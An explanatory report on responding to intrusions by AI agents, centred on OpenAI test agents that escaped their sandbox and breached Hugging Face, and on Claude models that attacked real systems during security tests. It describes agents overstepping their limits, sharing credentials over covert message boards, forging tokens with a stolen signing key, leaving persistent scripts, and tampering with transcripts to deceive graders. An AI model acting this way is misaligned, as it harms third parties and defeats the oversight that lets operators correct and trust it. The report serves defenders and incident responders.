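# Incident response after unauthorized access by AI agents: what was touched, whether data moved, and why activity stopped

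## What responders must establish, and from which records

Incident response is the work of detecting a break-in to computer systems, ending it, finding out what happened and repairing the damage. For most of its history, the intruder was a person or a program someone had written to break in. More recently, it has sometimes been an AI agent, an AI model that uses tools such as a command line or a web browser over many steps without a human directing each one. Some of these agents were acting on a human attacker's instructions. AI companies were testing others, and learned only days or months later that a test had reached someone else's systems.

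Investigators have to find out what the agent touched, whether data left its owner's control, and why the activity stopped. The evidence for each question is different, and a firm answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a Claude model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, which stopped its spread, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Running the package does not establish that a system lost data, and Anthropic describes stolen credentials from only one of the 15, a security company's automatic scanner. The model used those credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure, and removing the package could not undo the theft. The registry's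 records alone would have shown a responder the download count and the time of removal, but not the second break-in.

### Agents, runs and capture-the-flag tests

A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that passes it instructions, carries out its tool calls, returns the results and enforces limits. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the end. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic reported runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The operator is the person or organization that ran the agent, whether or not they intended any intrusion. An affected organization is one whose systems, accounts or data the agent reached without permission.

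One limit that a harness enforces is the token budget, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model may process or produce. When the budget is used up, the run ends, even if the agent is in the middle of a task. From outside, this can look exactly as if the agent chose to withdraw.

The transcript is the stored record of a run. It contains the instructions, the tool calls, their results and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts. This reasoning may not reflect everything that drives the action.

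Operators usually run risky tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a sandbox that gave each run its own container, with a command line and other tools, and controlled the network separately. Containers got software packages through an internal mirror called Artifactory so that they didn't have to contact the public registries, and the agents got out through this mirror. In Anthropic's case, the prompt told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, so they didn't have to break out.

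Anthropic's incidents all began in capture-the-flag tests, security exercises in which the organizers hide secret information, the flag, on a machine and the player has to break in and fetch it. Anthropic gave the model a fictional scenario, prescribed no method and set no limits on where to look. OpenAI's agents were taking a related test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In these incidents, things went wrong when the agent's target was no longer part of the test. Hostile commands in a transcript do not by themselves mark that moment, because the agent had been instructed to attack something and its commands may look identical before and after.

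### The main cases

Much of the public evidence comes from six incidents in 2026:

- In July, OpenAI agents left their sandbox and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs of the same test, attacked a real company that it had taken for its fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious PyPI package.
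- An internal Anthropic research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.
- In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

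### Two sets of records

The operator has transcripts and harness logs, while the affected organization usually has only its own records of logins, cloud activity, network traffic, and application requests. This difference matters for detection. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on July 23 and had identified its first three incidents by the next day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not detected anything. Their logs may well have held traces, but the organizations had no reason to look for them.

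Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cut off access on July 13. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI had the transcripts all that time but linked them to Hugging Face only on July 20, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

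An affected organization occasionally obtains something close to a transcript. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents used a machine at an outside hosting provider as their base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it. The company's technical timeline, quoted at length in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, matches those logs with records from its own servers, which was enough to reconstruct commands. Hugging Face could only infer that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, while OpenAI could check their motive against what the models had written.

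| Record | Usual holder | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Operator | The commands the agent issued, the results it got back, their order, and the reasons it wrote down | Effects the agent never saw, such as a stranger installing its package; what really drove a decision |
| Harness log | Operator | When a run began and ended, and whether it hit a limit such as the token budget | What a command did on someone else's machine |
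| Sandbox network log | Operator | Which outside addresses the sandbox contacted, and how much traffic passed | Which run was responsible, if many share one route or credential |
| Login log | Affected organization | Which account or token opened a session, when, and from which address | Who was holding the credential |
| Cloud audit log | Affected organization | Changes to machines, permissions and keys | Reads of individual files, unless the organization had switched that logging on |
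| Network log | Affected organization | Connections, and the volume of data in each direction | The contents of encrypted traffic; whether a transfer to an everyday service was a theft |
| Application or database log | Affected organization | Requests and queries | In many systems, what the reply contained |
| Files and logs on outside machines | Hosting companies, package registries | What the agent stored there, and sometimes who downloaded it | Anything the agent deleted, or that vanished when the machine shut down |

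All of this assumes that the records are intact, but an intruder with administrator rights may have altered them. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to deceive the automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received.

A log entry is stronger evidence than a missing one. If a database never recorded which rows it returned, having no record of theft is very weak evidence that no data was taken. Hugging Face was careful about this in its July 16 notice. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but said it had not finished assessing whether partner or customer data was affected.

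### What the guidance asks for, and what agents change

The standard US guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident as an occurrence that jeopardizes information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates law or security policy. The definition doesn't require the intruder to be human or to intend harm, so it covers unauthorized access by an escaped test agent.

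The guide asks responders to determine the sequence of events and the assets involved in each, and to look for root causes. They should log their own actions, preserve the integrity of what they collect, and record where it came from. The guide also warns that a team that checks only the machines it already knows about may underestimate the incident and leave it running elsewhere. It no longer explains how to do this work, because its authors judged that the practical details change too often for a fixed document.

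Most of this carries over to agents, but the question of why activity stopped fits less well. In the guide, responders end an intrusion by containing it and then removing the intruder's footholds. An agent can also stop without any defender's involvement, because its run ended or the model changed course.

Agents also work so fast that the rest of the advice is hard to follow. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days. Counting only those, the agents averaged nearly three actions a minute, day and night, a pace a person might sustain for only an hour. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected servers) in under 13 hours, over a weekend.

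There was also no single intruder to follow. Separate runs, assigned to separate tasks, passed credentials to one another through an improvised message board inside Artifactory. One run could find a key and another could use it, so either transcript alone would show only part of the theft. The activity also ran on what Hugging Face describes as a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes". When such a machine shuts down, the disk and memory that an investigator would normally copy can be lost. James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, similarly describes AI infrastructure in general as "ephemeral, often unlogged" in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a workshop in May.

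An AI agent's transcript can give the operator a written account of its decisions, which a human intruder seldom leaves. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually identified the target as a real system in its reasoning, which the target company's logs could not have shown. However, such reasoning may not reflect what a model believed, and Anthropic has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on their own words. An operator can also restart the same model from a stored point in the transcript and observe what it does, which is impossible with a human intruder. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, recommends that an AI incident policy cover procedures for reproducing incidents, as well as chain of custody for the affected systems and data.

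Guidance specific to AI incidents is recent. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* for defenders in October 2025. NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, followed a year later with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting, including collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence. The document is mainly for operators, meaning organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that this leaves victims exposed. The objection has some force because, although the practices include coordinating with affected parties, they are not written mainly for an organization that has just found an intruder in its network.

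NIST has been considering a similar question. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, divide AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harms from their misuse or malfunction. An escaped test agent involves both AI safety and ordinary security work, because its operator has to explain a malfunction while the affected organization has to deal with a break-in. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asks what guidance would suit incidents in which only the attacker uses AI. That guidance is still to come; in November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update of 800-61 and work on evidence collection among its future tasks (these agencies now use "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write "AI").

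The October practices also cover only "control incidents", which involve significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. This excludes intrusions in which a person directs an agent against a victim, several of which are on record. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark describes one that the security company Sysdig observed, in which an attacker's agent exploited a flaw in a programming notebook and took an internal database within an hour. A wiki page, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, recounts a campaign of about seven weeks in which one person used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets. The page also mentions Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 targets.

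In cases like these, responders may never see a transcript. The intruder may have one, and so may the company that hosts the model, if there is such a company and someone can identify it. If the intruder runs a downloadable model on private machines, there may be no copy at any outside company. The security company Gambit learned about the Mexican campaign because it recovered the attacker's own materials, which responders can't count on doing. Hugging Face at first believed it was facing an attacker of this sort. In its July 16 notice, the company wondered whether the model was a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one without any. It was neither, and OpenAI told Hugging Face whose agents they were four days after the notice.

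## Recognizing an agent, tracing its operator and stopping it

An organization that discovers an intruder has to start trying to stop it before knowing who or what it is. Finding out early that the intruder is an agent helps, because the damage may grow within hours, and an operator somewhere may have a transcript of the run and be able to end it.

### Signs that an intruder is an agent

Agents and people break in by much the same techniques, so responders have to tell them apart by how they behave. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that the Hugging Face intruder's speed and autonomy were new but its moves were not. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, lists these signs of an agent: parallel execution, repeated actions, attack paths that a person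 would not choose, and hallucinated text (fluent output that a model made up) in the logs.

Parallel activity is easy to see, but it shows only that the activity is automated, since ordinary scanning software also sends thousands of requests at once. The response to failure is stronger evidence of an agent. A simple script tries the same thing again or gives up, while an agent tends to try something else. On July 9, one of OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet from its sandbox, ran into the network controls, and then got out through Artifactory, the internal package mirror. A skilled person could have done that too, but probably not in hundreds of places at once, so the two signs together are much better evidence than either alone.

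Repetition is harder to interpret. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the agents kept repeating actions that had already succeeded, which the post-mortem attributed to parallel copies losing track of one another. That guess, made in July, was reasonable and partly right, but OpenAI later found that agents in separate runs had deliberately reproduced an attack that another agent had worked out. Agents also interfered with one another. One complained on the shared message board that another's programs were blocking its queue and that requests to pause them had gone unanswered. For a responder, repeated success may indicate several runs, but a badly written script can produce the same pattern.

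Odd artifacts are the strongest sign that a model is involved. Hugging Face's logs contained thousands of lines of incoherent text, and the agents left behind encryption keys that helped the defenders read what the agents had hidden. Incoherent text doesn't show that the model was acting alone, though, because a human attacker using AI tools can also leave it or plant it. The agents also routed commands through Hugging Face's own platform. The post-mortem's claim that no human would have done this is too confident, because human attackers have long hidden their commands in everyday web services.

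The post-mortem warns that these signs may not hold for later attacks, as models and harnesses improve or experienced people direct them. It advises defenders to discard malformed commands as routine noise and to look more closely at hallucinated text and stray reasoning. That makes sense for deciding which alerts to read first, but deleting the malformed commands would be a mistake, because the same error in two places can help link both to one run.

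An agent may also be hard to notice. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, wrote for the training organization SANS that the early probes of Hugging Face were each too minor to trigger an escalation. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by correlating them, using a language model to separate security signals from daily noise. Lee also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and fake servers, which agents have difficulty telling from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential, so any use of one is a reliable alarm. If each decoy is unique, it can also help with attribution, because an operator who finds one among its agents' files can tell where it came from.

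None of these signs identifies the operator or shows whether anyone intended the attack. In its July 16 notice, Hugging Face correctly identified an agent system, apparently built on a harness for security research, but mistook its operator for an attacker.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI was running the agents, so it already knew what it was dealing with. It still had to notice that they had gone beyond their test, and it had several chances to do so before they reached Hugging Face.

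In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep (a systematic check of which network services respond) inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

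OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A possible reason is that a test of hacking ability produces alerts that look like hacking, so responders who traced the sweep to such a test may have thought they had explained it. But knowing which test an action came from does not show whether the test permitted it. The delay also gave the agents time to go further. The first confirmed case of agents running their own code on the Artifactory server came on June 29, two days after the alert.

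The agents then exposed themselves by accident when their heavy use of Artifactory crashed it late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an account that nobody had authorized, unauthorized repositories, and add-ons that could run commands. Together, these showed that someone had taken over the server at administrator level. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, with the shared credential that the agents had exploited removed and the vulnerable paths blocked.

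At 12:56 that day, the new server refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, about 35 hours after the refusals, an agent opened a public bug-tracking page on the internet. By that afternoon the agents also had a new message board. The old one had consisted of files, but in the new one they wrote messages in directory names.

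The three refusals were weak evidence that the repair had worked. They showed only that the server rejected those requests while the cyber evaluations were still paused. A better test would have been to run the same agents against the rebuilt server, closely monitored and with no real route out, before resuming the full evaluation.

OpenAI also failed to connect what its own people knew. It says the leaders of the July 5 response were unaware of the message board, although the team in May and the responders on June 27 had both seen it. The leaders therefore treated the problem as a compromised server, when it was also a group of agents that had learned to cooperate. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists deleting the agents' messages among the measures OpenAI described at a conference in August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI,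 2026) calls the loss of the board a side effect of the rebuild, which fits better with leaders who didn't know it mattered. The preserved storage presumably still held the messages, but they would be of little help unless someone read them before the tests restarted.

Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI added no monitoring after learning that its agents were exploiting Artifactory. OpenAI's own findings partly support him. The company already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate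 is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with knowledge of the incident. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a cruder monitor would have had a good chance of catching them.

No further alert led to a response until July 19. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had ended their access and, three days earlier, published a notice. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual calls from Artifactory's roles to OpenAI's identity systems, which control permissions. The alert concerned new activity on OpenAI's own network, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face.

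### Joining the two investigations

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data, and did not yet suspect its own models.

The connection came through an account on an outside software storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had found the account's credentials in a public archive of leaked text and used the account for staging (storing data and tools for later use). While tracing the July activity, OpenAI's security team identified the account and preserved its files. Responders found the Hugging Face credentials in those files on July 20.

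Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. It also reported that its investigation had turned up the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Within a day of an unexplained alert on its own network, OpenAI knew that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face.

The hostname is probably the strongest of the three matches, because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research and few outsiders had any reason to use its name. The staging account is suggestive, though its leaked credentials were available to others. The two matching Hugging Face credentials may be weaker evidence, because the agents had found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too. Credentials that existed only inside Hugging Face's servers would be much stronger evidence, but OpenAI doesn't specify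 which kind these were. Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution, so the replacement of a credential doesn't prove it was stolen, but Hugging Face had separately found that an intruder had taken these two. The dates also fit. The actions that Hugging Face recovered, as quoted by Schneier, run from July 9 to July 13, and OpenAI found that its agents had used the staging account on the same days.

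The same method can work between any operator and affected organization. Each side lists the traces that the other might also have recorded, such as credentials, hostnames, network addresses, account names and file fingerprints. They can compare long random credentials by exchanging hashes, short values computed from a secret, so that neither has to send the secret. They then ask how many other people could have produced each match. A match on a common hacking tool or a large cloud provider's address proves almost nothing, while one on an internal hostname or an unpublished key can be nearly conclusive. Finally, they put both sets of records on one clock and check that each theft comes before the stolen item turns up elsewhere. The comparison works best if each side writes down its traces before seeing the other's, because a vague match looks more convincing to someone who already expects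 it.

Responders need to be particularly careful with names on machines, which may not identify the operator. The agents attacked Hugging Face from an application hosted by the cloud company Modal, and early accounts blamed the wrong parties. Fortune (2026) reported a correction that cleared Modal's own infrastructure, because the agents had entered only a customer's unsecured application. According to Dubach, an unknown third party had labeled that application CyberGym, the name of another security test. Responders who relied on the label would have contacted the wrong people.

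Outsiders can sometimes supply missing evidence. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) had noticed two public repositories where the agents left data, and its systems had automatically cataloged their contents and change history. An affected organization that doesn't know who the operator is can ask security companies, hosting providers and AI developers to search for the traces on its list.

It could also publish the list. Hugging Face's notice of July 16 did not include one. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname by then, publishing it might have let OpenAI recognize its own server several days earlier. But a deliberate attacker can learn from a public list what to change, and the list can expose other people whose accounts the agents used. Sending it privately to the likely AI developers avoids most of that risk.

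### Containing the agents without losing the evidence

Containment means stopping an intrusion from continuing or spreading. A sensible default for an operator is to take the steps below in order, although several people can take them almost at once.

| Measure | What it stops | What evidence it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| End or pause the runs | New actions by the agents | The memory and temporary disks of their sandboxes |
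| Copy storage and short-lived machines | Nothing by itself | Little, if it comes before any cleaning |
| Revoke credentials | Further use of stolen or forged access | The chance to see where else someone would use them |
| Remove footholds | Programs and accounts that outlast a run | The programs and accounts themselves |
| Lock the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | New runs of the same model | The chance to experiment on the model |

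Shutting down a sandbox stops the agent but can also wipe the machine's memory. Pausing the whole virtual machine is better where the system allows it, because this stops the agent and keeps the memory available for copying. Otherwise, responders can cut the network connection and copy what they can before shutting down. They have to work quickly, because the agent can still delete files after the connection is cut.

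Transcripts also need to be copied early. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that resetting a container wiped recent activity from the agent's transcript, though messages the agent had posted on the board survived. Some agents tried to trigger resets to wipe this activity, apparently without success by July 13. Others managed to make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. OpenAI had observed no such effect on its own logs, but Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The cases they found were small tests, and they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. An operator should therefore also preserve network logs and the contents of shared storage, which the agent would have to falsify separately.

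OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19. In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods (groups of containers that run together) that the models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had made. They blocked the evaluation from running. They at first denied research sandboxes all outbound network access, and eventually removed Artifactory from the sandbox environment. They also rebuilt the compromised cluster.

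Responders preserved the staging account's files before removing them from public view. The files contained the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two investigations. If responders had deleted the files to limit the exposure without preserving them first, they would have destroyed that evidence.

An affected organization can't end someone else's runs, so it has to start with its own systems. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, revoked credentials and rebuilt machines. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, partly because the agents had scattered code from security exercises that closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. When responders couldn't tell whether they were looking at exercise code or a real rootkit, they rebuilt the machine. Lee argues that this is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly invented.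 Rebuilding is a good way to get a service running safely again, but it destroys evidence on the machine, so responders who want to learn what the agents reached should copy the disk first.

### Locking the model away

Securing the systems is enough to contain a human intruder, but an AI agent's operator also has to deal with the model, because anyone who runs it again on a similar task may get similar behavior.

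OpenAI took longer over this than over the servers. By July 23, staff had reported that all runs of the internal research model's family were shut down, and the company had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted it from research access. The next day it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had seen little use and which the earlier search had missed. Large developers keep many checkpoints, so responders need a full inventory of them before they can accurately report that a model is off.

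Locking the weights can also hinder the investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model that had driven most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. That ruled out restarting the model from stored transcripts. Deleting the weights would have made such experiments permanently impossible. A sealed environment with no network, open only to a few named investigators, would contain the model nearly as well and still allow them to run these experiments.

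### What earlier agents left behind

Scripts that an agent installs and access tokens that it obtains can keep working after its run is stopped. The agents on Hugging Face's servers had installed a script that fetched new commands every five seconds, even if the run that installed it had ended. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that set automatic tripwires to send information back to the message board after their runs had finished. On July 9, agents also obtained access tokens for Artifactory that were valid for a year, far longer than any run.

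On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation gained administrator access to Artifactory using what earlier agents had left behind. Six days before, the earlier agents had stolen the server's signing key, which it uses to mark access tokens as genuine. They left an encrypted copy in a part of the server's cache that anyone on the system could read, along with the material for decrypting it and code for forging tokens. The July 19 agents, which ran on a different internal model with different later-stage training, found all of this, decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

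These agents kept their access through a signing key, so they did not need to break in again or install a hidden program. Revoking their token would not have kept them out, because anyone who holds the key can make another. Responders have to replace the key, which invalidates every token signed with it, and then delete copies of the old key from caches and other shared storage, including places that no current run is using. Shutting down only the model behind the July 13 theft would have left the key where the next model could find it.

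The agents stole the key from the rebuilt server after the cleanup of July 5 and 6, so it would be unfair to blame the cleanup for this. OpenAI didn't notice the theft for six days. The agents that built the second message board came from a model trained while the first board and its route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised communication of this kind, which probably made the agents more likely to think of building another board. The cleanup missed this because wiping the server removed the messages but not whatever the model had learned from that period, which was in its weights.

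### Stopping at once or watching longer

Responders sometimes let a human intruder continue for a while because watching can reveal hidden footholds and the intruder's identity. A hasty response may close one way in and alert the intruder, who can then use another. False alarms are another reason to wait, particularly at a company that runs thousands of hacking tests and would lose a lot of work by halting them at every alert.

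The case for watching the agents instead of stopping them is much weaker when their operator decides, because the operator already has all or most of the transcripts and learns little by letting the agents continue. Waiting can also do serious harm. On July 19, in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first move to stop the runs, the agents gained full control of the machine hosting Artifactory and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Responders also cannot expect to understand such an incident before they act. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still using AI to work through more than 7 billion logs in August.

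An affected organization has a better reason to keep watching, because it lacks the transcripts and blocking the intruder may remove its only view of what the intruder is doing. But its own data is at risk, so it is usually better to copy logs and machines while blocking access than to leave the access open.

IANS recommends deciding in advance which behavior counts as an incident (such as scanning, unauthorized use of credentials or attempts to get around controls) and how staff must then isolate the agent. Under such a rule, the port sweep of June 27 would have counted as an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem adds that someone should be authorized in advance to shut agents down in an emergency, so that nobody has to look for a manager on a weekend.

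OpenAI has since adopted a time limit. Its chain-of-thought monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On June 27, by contrast, the evaluation continued even though responders knew the alert was real. On July 19, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

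The rule still depends on a monitor recognizing the behavior as severe and on people doing what is expected of them. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and ultimately wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. By November 18 the company had extended its monitoring to all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

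Even a half-hour delay can be too long if responders pause only the run that set off the alert. On July 11, an agent first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC, and by 05:04 credentials from Hugging Face were on the message board, where every other agent could use them. By then, stopping the first agent would no longer have contained the theft. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt every run of a given evaluation or type of agent at once.

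## Reconstructing the timeline

Once the evidence is safe, investigators arrange it in a timeline. Each entry gives the time, the action, the agent run behind it, the affected system and the supporting records. Errors in the timeline carry over into the rest of the investigation. For example, if it places a password theft an hour too late, responders may dismiss a suspicious login during that hour as an employee's.

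### From raw records to a sequence of events

Investigators first have to collect the records, which can take months. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* counts 547 objects in the two public repositories that the company cataloged, and the company retrieved 510 of them. In September, outside researchers found more records in a public link-shortening service. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents had used the service to create almost a million links, each holding a fragment of text and the address of the next link. The researchers followed these chains and reassembled more than 80,000 payloads, mainly scripts that the agents had tried to run. Hugging Face said the payloads were duplicates of ones it already knew about, but it hadn't known about this list of links, which had been public for over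 two months.

Investigators then convert every timestamp to UTC and keep the original beside it. The conversion can change the date. The first action that Hugging Face recovered occurred at 02:28 UTC on July 9, when it was still the evening of July 8 in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

Converting the times does not correct a clock that was wrong. To measure the error, investigators can find an event that both systems recorded, such as a file upload, and compare the two times. If the error could be as much as four minutes, they can't tell from the times alone which of two events recorded three minutes apart came first.

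The published timelines may conflict on when the agents stole a key to Hugging Face's VPN, its private internal network. OpenAI puts the theft at 20:18 on July 11. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that at 20:23 the agents read a file with 136 production keys, and Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* places the VPN key in that file. If both times refer to the same theft, the agents had the key five minutes before they read the file. One of the clocks may have been off, or the agents may have read the file more than once. The original log entries would probably resolve the discrepancy.

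Investigators should merge log entries only when they record the same event. If the operator and the affected organization both logged one upload, it should become one entry with two references, but an agent uploading the same file twice needs two entries. Removing duplicates can shrink the record substantially. Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which came to a little over 70,000 messages and files.

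It also matters what the investigators are counting. Intelliway reports 181 enrollments in Hugging Face's VPN, each under a random machine name and a fresh address, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes them as 181 devices that the agent reached. That would be a more alarming finding, and the enrollment count doesn't establish it, because one machine can enroll many times.

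Investigators next group related actions, such as forty attempts to use the same stolen key. They should keep the record of each action within the group, because one success is easy to miss among many failures.

Investigators also need to link each action to a run. The most reliable way is to use identifiers that the harness assigns, such as run or container numbers, and names that agents give themselves are much less reliable. Wijk and colleagues initially thought that "PHASEONE" was a phase of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. Two agents with the same task used it, one that started the main message board and a later one that organized much of the work. Treating them as one agent would have attributed one run's actions to the other. An affected organization often can't link actions to runs at all. Hugging Face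 wrote of "the agent", although roughly 700 agents took part in the attack.

Finally, investigators look for each action in the records of the system that it supposedly affected, and give it one of these labels:

- Attempted: the agent issued the command, but nothing reliable shows that it worked.
- Succeeded: one reliable record, such as the result that the harness returned, shows that it worked.
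- Confirmed: a second, independent record shows the same effect.

An action may need more than one entry because it can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Starting on July 9, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with their own to try to get a test machine to run it. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other run had fetched or executed the image. The timeline would therefore list the replacement as confirmed and the takeover of the test machine as attempted.

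Cloud logs can make activity look more destructive than it was. According to Hatagale, the agents sent destructive cloud commands only in dry-run mode, which checks whether a command would be allowed without carrying it out. Someone reading the log in a hurry might list these commands as attempts to destroy something.

Separate documents may draw on the same source. For example, OpenAI's event table and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues agree on the outline of July 11, but both rely on records that OpenAI held. Hugging Face's server logs are independent of those records, but the many articles that summarize Hugging Face's timeline add no independent evidence.

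### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face published its reconstruction in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on July 27, 2026. The summary, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from July 9 at 02:28 UTC to July 13 at 14:14 UTC. Hugging Face's interactive replay gives the exact total as 17,613, and the daily figures that noze reports add up to the same number.

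| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping OpenAI's sandbox and setting up channels for commands |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers and network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

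About 28% of the total actions took place on July 9 and 10, before the first confirmed leak of secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers, so the total is not a count of actions inside the company's systems. It is also a minimum, because it includes only what Hugging Face could recover.

Most of the detail came from logs that Hugging Face recovered from the outside machine the agents used as their base. The company translated the entries into the commands the agents had run and the programs they had submitted to the machine's code-testing application. It then looked for the same actions in its own logs, particularly those from the servers that process datasets and from its API, the interface other programs use to access the platform.

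The logs from the outside machine cover only what the agents did through that machine, but the agents had other routes to the internet. In one case, they used a website screenshot service to fetch data and then read it from the image. For actions like these, Hugging Face would have to rely on its own logs.

The two companies' timelines also disagree about when the agents took over the outside machine. According to noze, Hugging Face found them running commands there with full administrator rights from 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI dates the first execution of code there to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. The earlier time is probably right, because it comes from logs on the machine itself and the agents had already shared complete instructions for breaking in at 03:32. OpenAI's "first confirmed" times are best treated as the latest times the activity could have begun.

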